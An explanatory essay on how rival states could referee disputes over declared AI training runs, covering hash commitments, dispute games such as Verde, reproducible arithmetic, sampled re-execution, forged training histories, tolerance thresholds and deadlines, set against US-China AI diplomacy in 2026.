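# Who would referee disputes over AI training claims between rival states

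## Training claims, rival states and the need for a referee

A training claim is a state's statement about how it, or a company under its jurisdiction, trained an AI model, such as how much computation the training took or which data went into it. No treaty yet limits the training of AI systems. If states conclude one, they will have to judge each other's compliance largely from such claims, because training happens inside data centres and the best evidence of it is in the owner's files. Sooner or later one state will call another's claim false. Computer scientists have devised protocols, called dispute games, that narrow such a disagreement to one small calculation. A referee must still do that calculation, and both states must accept the result. When two governments suspect each other of cheating, it is not obvious who could be the referee, or whether a machine might do the job better than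 a person or an agency.

### What happens in a training run

A large AI model consists of a long list of numbers, its weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. A language model predicts the next token, a word or a fragment of one. In training, computers adjust the weights in many small steps. At each step, they run the model on a batch of examples from the training data, measure the error in its predictions, and calculate which small change to each weight would reduce that error. The optimizer, a separate piece of software, then makes the changes and stores some running averages for the next step.

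Training runs last for weeks or months and hardware fails, so developers save checkpoints at intervals, which are copies of the model's weights and the optimizer's state. With a checkpoint, the data and the settings, a developer can resume training after a failure. An outsider with the same materials could check part of the run by re-execution, which means recomputing that part and comparing the result with the next checkpoint.

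Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes six operations per weight per token. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 1.33 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.33 × 10^12, or 8 × 10^23 operations. A larger model trained on less data can reach the same total, so a government that declares only the total discloses fairly little, since it reveals neither the number of weights nor the number of tokens.

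### Which claims a treaty could turn on

Checking such statements is called verification, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* briefly surveys what it could cover. The Board regards computing power as one of the most promising places to start. Frontier training needs enormous amounts of it, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Chips and data centres are physical objects, harder to hide or copy than data and algorithms, and a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A cap on total computation is also easy to specify, but it is crude, because the same number of operations can produce a translation system or a tool for breaking into computers.

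A treaty could instead regulate data, for example by forbidding developers to train on certain biological or military material, or procedure, for example by having them promise to stop at agreed points and run safety tests. The Board counts the origin of training data, compliance with safety protocols and the amount of computation among the things that others can verify now or in the near future. It is much less hopeful about verifying the inner workings of a finished model, because current interpretability techniques are not reliable enough to prove anything about them to another party. Negotiators therefore have a practical reason to limit how developers train a model rather than what happens inside it afterwards.

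### State A and State B

Suppose two states agree that no training run may exceed 10^24 operations and that each will declare its large runs to the other. State A declares a run of 100,000 steps and 8 × 10^23 operations. State B says the declaration is false.

State A, the claimant, made the training claim and holds the records. State B is the challenger. Technical papers usually call them the prover and the verifier, but "verifier" can mislead, because the verifier is a party to the dispute and has its own interests. The referee is whoever both states have agreed to believe about a disputed step.

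State A says it used 8 × 10^18 operations per step and stopped at 80% of the cap, so another 25,000 steps of the same size would have brought it to the limit. If it really trained for 130,000 steps, it used 1.04 × 10^24 operations and broke the treaty. It would have reached the same total in the declared 100,000 steps if each batch had been 30% larger than declared. State B might also accept the total but dispute State A's claim that it left out the forbidden data. State B can use satellite images and electricity bills to establish that a data centre was busy, but not which of these things happened. Even tamper-detecting power meters inside the building would not be enough because, as the Board notes, they cannot show what the chips were computing.

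An agreement without a cap could also produce disputes of this kind. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines an agreement in which the United States and China must declare in advance, and submit to monitoring, any training run above a set amount of computation, with no limit on the size of declared runs. Daley considers this weaker than a limit on capability but still useful, because each side gets warning of what the other is building. A "jointly governed technical secretariat" would receive narrowly specified records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for access when something looked wrong. Daley acknowledges that a state has little reason to give its rival any warning if it expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and that no method of verification will change that. Likewise, a referee would be useful to State A and State B only if both want the treaty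 to survive.

### Why State A does not simply hand over its records

If State A opened its files to settle the dispute, it would give away the model itself, because the final checkpoint is the model. A government that received a copy could run it, build on it and search it for weaknesses, all for almost no money, though the model may have cost State A hundreds of millions of dollars. The data and settings would show how to train it again. The Board describes a trade-off between transparency and security, in which even a data centre's location or capacity may expose something of strategic value.

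Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that in arms control, the access that reassures one state about another's compliance can also reveal vulnerabilities to exploit in a later crisis or war. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Daley says neither figure came from a technical expert and each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each one also gave spies an opportunity. The two sides also had other differences, and that year's treaty did not cover underground tests.

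Even full disclosure might not end the dispute. If State A hands over everything, State B could recompute part of the run and announce that the results do not match. State A could answer that State B made a mistake, altered a file, or wants a pretext for leaving the treaty. State B could say that the files it received were never the real ones. Other governments, having seen neither the files nor the recomputation, would have no way to tell which state is right. So State A needs a way to keep its records secret while ensuring they cannot be altered later, and both states need someone to examine the records when they disagree.

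### Fixing the records with a commitment

A cryptographic hash function can fix the contents of a file by turning a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used standard, turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba. With a capital letter, "Hello" produces a string that begins 185f8db3 and bears no resemblance to the first. The designers of such functions aim to make it infeasible, with any realistic amount of computing, to recover an unknown file from its string or to find two files with the same string.

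State A can therefore publish a checkpoint's hash, called a commitment, on the day it saves the checkpoint, and keep the checkpoint itself in a vault. If State B raises a dispute a year later, State A shows the file to the referee, who hashes it and compares the result with the published hash. A match means that State A has not replaced the checkpoint since publishing the hash. State B learns nothing about the weights from the hash.

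State A must attach a long random string to the record before hashing it, and disclose that string only together with the record. If it hashed only the number of steps, State B could hash every whole number up to a million, which takes a computer about a second, and see which hash matches.

The method is practical even for records as large as real ones. A checkpoint of a model with 100 billion weights takes up 1.2 terabytes if it stores two optimizer averages per weight and uses four bytes for each number. If State A saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, it ends up with 100 checkpoints totaling 120 terabytes, but the commitments to all of them fit on a couple of printed pages.

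A commitment proves only that a record has not changed. If State A fabricated its records before committing to them, the hashes will still match. Someone therefore has to test whether the numbers in each checkpoint follow from those in the one before. The Board acknowledges that a third-party auditor whom everyone trusts may be hard to find, and its members see this as an argument for building verification into the hardware.

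### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The published terms of the arrangements between the United States and China, and of the new UN forums on AI, include no body to verify training claims and no procedure for disputes about them. The two countries matter most here because they have most of the computing power. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports the UN scientific panel's figures, which give the United States roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%.

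Official talks on AI between the United States and China have been intermittent. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the administration in Washington changed, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, two years after the Geneva meeting. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds that gap remarkable given the pace of the technology.

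The two countries reached the agreement during Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese list of results, in which AI is seventh of eight. The two sides set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange due in November. The White House account is much the same, except that it calls the technology "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The list does not require either side to declare a training run, so a referee would currently have nothing to rule on.

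Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China's official summary contained one line on AI, about preventing security risks and keeping the technology "always under human control". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but offered no details. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That understanding concerns the use of AI in war, not training. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Public accounts of the summit do not make clear whether the dialogue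 held its November session. The presidents are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

People who follow these talks closely do not expect them to produce binding limits soon. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (China Daily, 2026) reports on a discussion held in Washington in October. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, was asked there whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. "The short answer is no," he replied, citing different perceptions of risk and a lack of the data such negotiations require. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution proposed "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, which could be expanded gradually. These judgements concern the next round or two of talks. They suggest that states will not use a referee for some time, but they are not a reason to put off preparing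 one, which may take years.

All 193 members of the United Nations took part in its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues note that the dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, presented its first report at the Geneva session. The panel's co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations, saying these would politicise its work of assembling evidence. A panel that avoids giving advice for that reason is unlikely to want to rule on whether a member state has lied. China is meanwhile promoting a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively based in Shanghai. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, and Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation.

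## How a dispute game narrows a disagreement to one checkable step

A referee who had to repeat State A's whole training run would need a data centre about as large as State A's, and very few organisations have one. Cryptographers were studying a similar problem, called refereed delegation, before large language models existed. A client with a weak computer gives the same job to several powerful servers and, when their answers differ, has to find the right one without redoing the job. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described a protocol that works for any efficiently computable function and gives the client the right answer as long as one server is honest. Their journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), describes a prototype for ordinary Windows programs that they ran on commercial cloud servers.

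### The first point of divergence

A computer runs a program in steps, each of which turns one snapshot of its memory into the next. Let x₀, x₁, …, xₙ be the snapshots that State A reports, and y₀, y₁, …, yₙ those that State B reports after running the same program. Both runs start from the same snapshot, so x₀ = y₀, but they end with different results, so xₙ ≠ yₙ. There must therefore be a first position i at which xᵢ ≠ yᵢ, and the snapshots just before it are equal. This means the two states claim to have carried out the same instruction on the same numbers and got different results. At most one can be right, and a referee can find out which, if either, by carrying out that one instruction.

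The referee can find a step where the parties agree on the snapshot before it and disagree on the one after it, without reading every hash. It asks both parties for the hash of the snapshot halfway through, then repeats this in the second half if the hashes match and in the first half if they differ. Each round halves the number of steps left, so 100,000 steps take 17 rounds (2^17 is 131,072).

The guarantee requires only one honest party, not a majority. If five parties give five different answers and one is honest, the honest one wins every comparison and the referee catches the other four. "Honest" here means that a party did the computation correctly and reported the result, so a state whose chips made an undetected error would lose even if it had not lied.

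If no party is honest, the referee still catches all but one of them and accepts the false answer of the one that remains. Suppose State A cheated at step 60,000, and State B, which wants a pretext for leaving the treaty, invents a discrepancy at step 20,000. The referee recomputes step 20,000, finds State B wrong and upholds State A's false claim. A ruling for State A therefore proves that State B reported something untrue, but it proves State A's claim only if one of the two was honest.

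### Searching the checkpoints

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) adapted refereed delegation to neural networks in *Verde*. Most of them work at Gensyn, a company that wants to create a market for machine learning on computers whose owners do not know or trust one another. In their protocol, the parties agree on the model's structure, initial weights, training data, optimizer and batch size, and each party then trains the model from that specification. State B would need materials that State A wants to keep secret, but we assume for now that it has found a way to train the model.

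The snapshots in Verde are checkpoints, and the parties send the referee only the hashes of these checkpoints. Hashing a checkpoint after every step would be slow for large models. On a computer with Apple's M3 chip, Arun and colleagues needed about 2.5 seconds to hash the weights and optimizer state of a model with 1 billion weights, and about 15 seconds for one with 8 billion. At 15 seconds each, 100,000 hashes would take more than 17 days. The parties therefore save checkpoints at wide intervals during training and add the ones in between only where a dispute requires them.

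Suppose State A and State B each saved 20 checkpoints over the 100,000 steps, one every 5,000, and their runs first diverge at step 63,418. The referee compares the two lists of hashes, which agree up to step 60,000 and differ at 65,000. Both states go back to their checkpoint at 60,000 and repeat the next 5,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 250. The new lists agree up to 63,250 and differ at 63,500. The states repeat those 250 steps with a checkpoint every 12 or 13, which narrows the divergence to between steps 63,412 and 63,425. They then repeat those 13 steps with a hash after each, and the hashes agree after step 63,417 and differ after 63,418.

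| Level | Spacing with 20 checkpoints | Steps re-run | Spacing with 100 checkpoints | Steps re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 250 | 5,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 12 or 13 | 250 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 13 | – | – |
| Total | | 5,263 (5.3%) | | 1,010 (1.0%) |

With N checkpoints per level, each party repeats 1/N of the run, then 1/N of that part, and so on. The total is a geometric series:

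1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

For N = 20 this is 1/19, or 5.3%, and for N = 100 it is 1/99, or 1.0%. If the original run took 90 days, the search would take the same computers just under five days with N = 20 and about 22 hours with N = 100. For the faster search, State A would have to keep 120 terabytes of checkpoints instead of 24.

Very little data passes between the parties and the referee. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so four lists of 20 hashes total about 2.5 kilobytes. Because the lists are short, Arun and colleagues replaced the binary search with a single exchange per level, in which each party sends its whole list.

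Most of the extra computation comes before any dispute, because the challenger also has to do the entire training run. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* proposes reducing this work by having the verifier repeat only one randomly chosen interval between checkpoints. If a trainer falsified one interval in 100, a single check would have a 1% chance of catching it. Gensyn relies on a penalty far larger than the trainer's fee to make cheating unprofitable despite those odds. Two governments would have trouble finding an equivalent penalty, because a state that expects a decisive military advantage from cheating may not care about a fine.

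### Searching inside the disputed step

A referee could stop here and repeat step 63,418 in full. The step takes 8 × 10^18 operations, so a single chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would need about five and a half hours, if its memory could keep up. But the referee would first have to receive the checkpoint, which is the model itself. Arun and colleagues continue the search mainly to save the referee computation and data transfer, but for rival states secrecy is a stronger reason.

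A training step consists of many operations, called operators, such as multiplying two matrices. They form a graph whose arrows run from each operator to the operators that use its output. The graph covers the whole step, including the optimizer's update. All parties list the operators in the same order.

Both states now repeat the disputed step and write a short record for each operator. The record contains the operator's name and settings, a list of the operators it is connected to, and a hash of each input and output array of numbers. Each state hashes its records and sends the list of hashes to the referee, who finds the first hash that differs between the two lists and asks both states to disclose the corresponding record.

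Verde uses a Merkle tree to prevent a dishonest state from changing its account between the two searches. Each party hashes its records, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains. The party submits this last hash for the checkpoint in the first search. When it later sends the list of records, the referee combines them in the same way and checks that the result matches. A Merkle tree also allows a short proof that it contains a particular record, about 20 hashes long for a tree with a million records. The states would have to agree on this format before training begins, because an ordinary hash of a checkpoint file does not cover the operators that produced it.

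### What the referee does with the two records

The two disclosed records must differ somewhere, and what the referee does next depends on where.

If the parties name different operators or connections, one of them has built the graph incorrectly. The referee checks the agreed specification to see which one, and doesn't need to calculate anything.

If the parties' hashes for an input differ, the referee finds out where the input came from. A weight comes from the checkpoint at the start of the step, which both parties accept, so the referee asks each of them to prove that its version belongs to that checkpoint's Merkle tree. Only a party with the true value can do this. Other inputs are outputs of earlier operators. The parties agree on all earlier records, so the referee only has to open the relevant one and compare its hash with theirs.

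The referee needs to recompute only if the records agree on the operator and all its inputs but give different outputs. In this one-step check, the referee obtains the input arrays from the parties, checks them against the agreed hashes, runs the operator and compares the result with the two claimed outputs. If the operator is still too large for the referee to run, the parties can divide it into smaller ones and continue the search.

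Suppose State A secretly used batches 30% larger than it declared, and State B ran the declared program correctly. At the first step with a larger batch, State A can record either the batch it used or the one it declared. If it records the batch it used, the hash will not match the declared data, and the referee will see this without any arithmetic. If it records the declared batch, some operator's output will not follow from its inputs, and the referee will discover this by recomputing the output.

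### Why honest parties can get different numbers

The procedure assumes that two parties who do the same computation correctly get exactly the same bits, but on ordinary AI hardware they usually do not. A difference in the last digit of one weight changes the checkpoint's hash completely, so two honest states would seem to disagree from the first steps.

Computers store floating-point numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the sum. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. Adding the first two gives 0, and adding 1 gives 1. If the computer adds the last two first, the exact result is −65,503, which the format can't represent, so the computer rounds it to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

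A chip multiplies large matrices by adding up thousands of products for each entry of the result, and different chips divide this work among their cores differently. Badash and colleagues found that one short product comes out as 0 on NVIDIA's L40S chip and as 0.0020 on its A100. Such differences accumulate over a training run. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same model on three types of NVIDIA chip with the same software, random seed and settings meant to make results repeatable, but the resulting models still differed.

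Arun and colleagues solve this with RepOps, a library of operators that always add numbers in the same order. The entries of a matrix product do not depend on one another, so a chip may calculate them in any order or all at once. But within each entry, RepOps adds the products in sequence from first to last on every chip. The library also has its own versions of functions such as the exponential and the sine, which manufacturers implement differently.

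A fixed order leaves some of a chip's cores idle. Arun and colleagues measured how much longer RepOps takes than PyTorch, the standard software, with both using 32-bit numbers:

| Model | Chip | Extra time, running the model | Extra time, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million weights) | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT (66 million weights) | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
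| Llama, 1 billion weights | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

An overhead of 67% means that training takes 1.67 times as long. The overhead is highest for small matrices because they leave too little work to do in parallel. Multiplying matrices of size 256 took about three times as long as usual, while for large ones the overhead settled at about 35% on the T4 chip and 60–70% on the RTX 3090. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure for large matrices, under 30%. DistilBERT also uses several operators that the team had not tried to speed up. Even with a second party repeating the run, the total computation stays below ten times the original, whereas a cryptographic proof that would make the referee unnecessary takes at least 10,000 times as much.

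Srivastava and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, in which the trainer calculates with more digits than it needs, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded in close cases so that the auditor can round the same way. This slows training by only 20–40%, but Arun and colleagues object that the method fails if an error ever grows beyond the extra digits. For the 117-million-weight version of GPT-2, a small language model, it also produces about 18 megabytes of rounding records per step, or 1.8 terabytes over 100,000 steps. Other methods, such as *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025), allow small numerical differences and have the referee check whether a result lies within a tolerance.

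### From one chip to a cluster

The version of Verde published in 2025 could not have handled State A's run. RepOps worked only with 32-bit numbers, because chips follow the common arithmetic standard less consistently at lower precision, but developers mostly train in 16 bits or fewer. RepOps also covered only computations on a single chip per party. A model with 100 billion weights does not fit on one chip, and when a cluster trains it, the chips have to add their results together. The order of that addition also affects the result.

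Gensyn's researchers have since dealt with both limits, with some overhead. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using 48 of NVIDIA's H100 chips and mostly 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. They fixed the order in which the chips combine their results and made the sequence of training examples independent of the number of machines. They hashed the full state after each of the 80,957 steps, which took about 6 seconds per step. The run stopped several times, and whenever they resumed from an earlier checkpoint, they could compare the repeated steps with the earlier hashes. Anyone can now download the data and checkpoints and replay a step on a single ordinary processor or graphics chip, including Apple's.

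Even without the hashing, training was 5.2 times slower than with standard software on all 48 chips, and 6.8 times slower on eight. At the lower figure, a 90-day run would take 468 days on the same hardware. Governments seem unlikely to accept that delay for their most important models. By the usual rule of thumb, training OPEN-1B also took only about 4 × 10^21 operations, roughly 1/200 of what State A declared. RepOps is proprietary, so two governments would need access to its code before they could use it.

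More recent work suggests that the cost can come down a long way. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, point out that a fixed order is not enough at low precision, because chips from different manufacturers round intermediate results differently. They avoid rounding during the sum instead. In the 4-bit format they use, a number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign, times a power of two that it shares with 31 neighbours. All the products in a sum are therefore whole-number multiples of one small unit. Call the whole numbers behind the k-th product aₖ and bₖ. If

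Σ |aₖbₖ| < 2^24,

then every partial sum fits into the 24 significant bits in which the chip keeps its running total. As long as the unit itself is neither too large nor too small for the format, the chip never has to round, and the order of the additions makes no difference.

Adding up all these products to test the condition would double the work, so CertiSum first tries a quick upper bound, such as the sum of all |aₖ| times the largest |bₖ|, calculated from figures collected once per row. If it cannot certify a result, it recomputes it exactly. With CertiSum, AMD and NVIDIA chips produced identical bits throughout 200 training steps of a model with 8 billion weights. With the manufacturers' own software, the two chips' measured errors differed from the start, at one point by 20%. For larger inputs, CertiSum added 11.8% to 60.5% to the time per step, but it was still at least as fast as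 ordinary 16-bit training.

These experiments used at most four chips, and a frontier run uses many thousands, so nobody yet knows how much overhead exact reproducibility would add at that scale. The method also has to be in place from the first training step, so a treaty would have to prescribe the arithmetic in advance, and the parties could not use the game to settle disputes about existing models trained in the ordinary way. To agree on the arithmetic, they might use a tool like the one in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), which determines from the compiled code of two programs whether they are bitwise equivalent and handles code for both NVIDIA and AMD chips.

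### How small the referee can be

Before any dispute, the referee needs the agreed specification of the model and the program, including the rules of arithmetic. It also needs commitments to the initial weights, training data and checkpoints. Arun and colleagues give their referee the actual initial weights and data, but the search uses them only to settle which values the parties agreed on, and a Merkle tree's hash can do that. During the dispute, the referee receives lists of hashes and two records. It receives numbers from inside the model only if the outputs differ.

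The referee can use a modest computer. Arun and colleagues estimate that checking one operator takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The largest operator in most language models breaks down into pieces that each need a few dozen megabytes of memory. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 1.4 × 10^11 operations, which a good laptop can do in seconds. One of State A's training steps takes nearly 60 million times as many. If the parties narrow the dispute to a single entry of the result, the referee has to add up 4,096 products. At two bytes per number, the inputs fit into 16 kilobytes.

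The referee does not need to own the same chips as State A. Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of NVIDIA chips round and add when they multiply matrices, and wrote a program that imitates them on an ordinary processor. It matched the chips bit for bit in every test, including tests on 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. The owner of the chips does not have to change anything or accept slower training, but the referee must know which chip did the work. The program covers only matrix multiplication, so the parties would still have to fix the order of all other sums. If the arithmetic gives the same bits on any make of chip, a cautious referee could run the check on computers from several manufacturers and compare the results.

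The process still reveals part of State A's model. If the disputed operator multiplies by a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of weights, the referee sees about 17 million weights, or 0.017% of the model. That is far too little to run the model, but a state might still object to showing it to a foreign official. A challenger who could provoke many disputes might also collect more weights.

The referee also has to set deadlines, because the search stops when one party stops answering. In the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, a trainer who does not disclose a requested hash in time can fail the audit for that reason alone. State A and State B would have to agree beforehand that silence counts as a loss and on who may declare it.

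## What the one-step check leaves undecided

A referee needs authority more than arithmetic to rule that a silent party has lost. Someone with authority must also decide whether the records are genuine, how close two results must be to count as matching, what an error means, and whether the treaty forbids what State A did. The papers on dispute games mostly assume answers to these questions.

### A challenger with nothing to compare

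State B can play the dispute game only if it has run the same program on the same data, because the game begins by finding the first difference between the two states' hashes. State B does not have State A's data, code or starting weights, so it cannot produce the second set of hashes. Yao and colleagues designed their method for models with public weights, or for settings where an authorised verifier can repeat the work.

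The usual remedy is sampled re-execution, which Gensyn has proposed for commercial training. For rival states, a body allowed to see the confidential material would repeat a few randomly chosen intervals between State A's committed checkpoints. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose this for declared training runs in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper written mostly at the American research organisation RAND. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, built a version for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model. They estimate that a five-member committee could audit 5% of a million-step run, in intervals of 2,000 steps, with 14.3% more computation than unverified training. Auditing the same share one step at a time would raise the total to 16 times the computation of unverified training, because the members would have to load and authenticate many more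 checkpoints.

Sampling greatly increases the referee's workload. Rerunning an interval of 1,000 steps from State A's run takes 8 × 10^21 operations, nearly 60 billion times as many as a one-step check on a large matrix. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, one chip would take 231 days, and 100 chips would take about 12 days to rerun five such intervals. The referee would also have to hold complete checkpoints, the training data for each interval and the code. A laptop would no longer be enough, and the referee would have to run a guarded data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". Su and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the starting model and the data are public, and their audits give no privacy.

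Sampling also combines the roles of accuser and judge. In the dispute game, State B makes the accusation, the referee decides, and anyone with the two records can repeat the decisive calculation. Under sampling, a facility that replays an interval and reports a mismatch fills both roles. The states could separate them by treating the facility as the challenger. It would play the dispute game against State A over that interval, and a referee would recompute the one operator on which they differ. That would expose a facility that invented a mismatch, but not one that wrongly reported a match, because nobody would then have anything to dispute.

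Someone also has to draw the sample, after State A has committed its records and in a way State A cannot predict. Otherwise State A could train honestly only in the intervals it expects the referee to check. Su and colleagues calculate the selection from the commitments and a random number that becomes public only later.

### Whether the records describe the real run

A successful replay shows that each checkpoint follows from the one before under the declared program, but not that State A produced its model with that program. Replay tests only whether a declaration is what Baker and colleagues call faithful, meaning that running the declared program gives the declared results. They distinguish this from uniqueness, which means that nobody could practically have produced the declaration without running that program.

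Suppose State A trains on forbidden biological data and then prepares a false history for the finished model. It hides the final weights in the "data" file and writes a program that looks like training but copies them in a little at each step. State A runs this program once, using far less compute than real training, and commits to the resulting checkpoints. A referee who repeats any interval will get exactly the committed result, as would State B if it somehow had the files.

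One group of defences restricts what State A may choose. The states can require that the starting weights and the order of the data come from a random number outside State A's control, which defeats forgeries that need a carefully arranged sequence. A checker can test whether each checkpoint has memorised the most recent examples, as real models tend to, or whether performance improves with computation at the usual rate. It can also insist that the code has the form of gradient descent:

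Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

Here Wᵢ stands for the weights after i steps, and each g is a gradient, a list of slopes showing how the error changes with each weight. The update rule u must be simple, and Baker and colleagues suggest a limit of 10,000 characters of Python. Code of this form cannot just overwrite the weights with stored values. But these tests are heuristics backed by few experiments, and Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which of them would be enough. A random data order also cannot be used when the model generates its own training examples as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning.

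The states could also collect evidence that State A did not write. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes devices on the data centre's network cables that hash the traffic as it passes. Whatever the source of the hashes, somebody has to receive them during training, record when each one arrived and store them safely. If State A could deliver all its commitments on the last day of the year, it would have had the whole year to prepare a forgery.

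### When close enough counts as equal

Unless the states fix the arithmetic in advance, as with RepOps, they need a rule for how much an honest rerun may differ from the original.

Yao and colleagues' system, TAO, starts from the standard for floating-point arithmetic. In the 32-bit format, each addition introduces a relative error of at most u = 2^−24, or about 6 × 10^−8. If a chip adds n numbers in sequence, its result differs from the true sum by at most

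γ × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u).

For 4,096 numbers whose absolute values add up to 1,000, the limit is 0.24. If the rounding errors are random and independent, an honest result will stay within about 0.015 more than 99.9% of the time. A machine can apply either limit without being told which chip did the work.

For the language models that Yao and colleagues tested, the measured differences between real chips were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits, which leaves room for cheating. By adding tiny errors throughout Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, they could make it choose a different next token in up to 2.4% of attempts while staying within the tighter of the two limits.

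Yao and colleagues also measured how much honest results vary. They ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of NVIDIA chip, recorded the largest differences for each operator, and tripled them to get a threshold. None of their attacks succeeded within these thresholds, and no honest run in their tests exceeded them. But the thresholds are based on measurements and haven't been proven. When a disputed result lies within the theoretical limit, a committee decides by majority vote, after each member runs the operator and compares the result with the threshold. Yao and colleagues tested all this on finished models. For training, they only outline how the parties would first find the disputed step.

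Su and colleagues apply a similar idea to training. A committee member replays an interval and ends up with slightly different weights from those the trainer committed. The member then calculates the gradient on the same batch at both sets of weights and compares the two. The differences must stay below a boundary at each of 23 percentiles, so the check can detect large deviations in a few numbers even when the average difference is small. To set the boundary, they measured the differences that arise from honest computation on ten types of chip. In one simulated fraud, roughly the reverse of State A's, the trainer declared batches of ten parts but used nine. The check caught this every time, with differences typically more than 1,000 times larger than allowed. The largest model in these experiments had 4 billion weights, and most tests trained about 25 million of them. The method does not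 cover tampering aimed at the optimizer's state.

The harder cases for rival states are honest results that fail the check. Su and colleagues found that this happened in less than 0.5% of checks when the training setup stayed the same, but in 1.1% when they applied a boundary measured on one dataset to another. At the 1.1% rate, an honest state would have a 24% chance (1 − 0.989^25) of failing at least one of 25 independent checks. State A would then face an accusation of breaking a treaty, whereas a commercial supplier would lose a deposit. A wider boundary makes false accusations rarer but cheating easier, so whoever sets it decides which mistake is worse. That decision will recur because new chips and software can push honest results outside the old boundary.

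Both teams assume that most committee members are honest. If State A lost a vote three to two, it could say that the three were friends of State B, and the dispute would then be about who chose the committee.

### Deadlines and silence

In TAO, a coordinator records the commitments, opens a period for challenges and sets a time limit for each round of the game. A party that misses a limit loses the round, and if nobody challenges in time, the result becomes final. Yao and colleagues ran their coordinator as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, though they note that a trusted central service could do the same job. A program can establish that no answer arrived by the deadline, but it can't determine why.

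State A might have a good reason for not responding in time. Searching for the disputed step with 20 checkpoints per level would occupy its original cluster for almost five days, and it may since have replaced the chips. Its data centre may have lost power, or State B may have attacked its network in order to win by default. A guilty state could stall indefinitely if the referee accepted every excuse, but rejecting them all would give the other side a reason for sabotage. The states could agree on extensions for events that an outsider can confirm, but someone would still have to decide whether such an event had occurred.

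Cankaya treats missing records more severely than wrong results. If State A cannot produce a file that it committed to, or the file does not match its hash, State A fails the challenge. If the file matches but the replay gives a different result, an investigation follows. This seems reasonable, since a state has more control over keeping its files than over whether a computation goes wrong. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, or presume that a state that refuses is hiding a substantive one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. A referee could establish the procedural violation without reaching a conclusion about the training.

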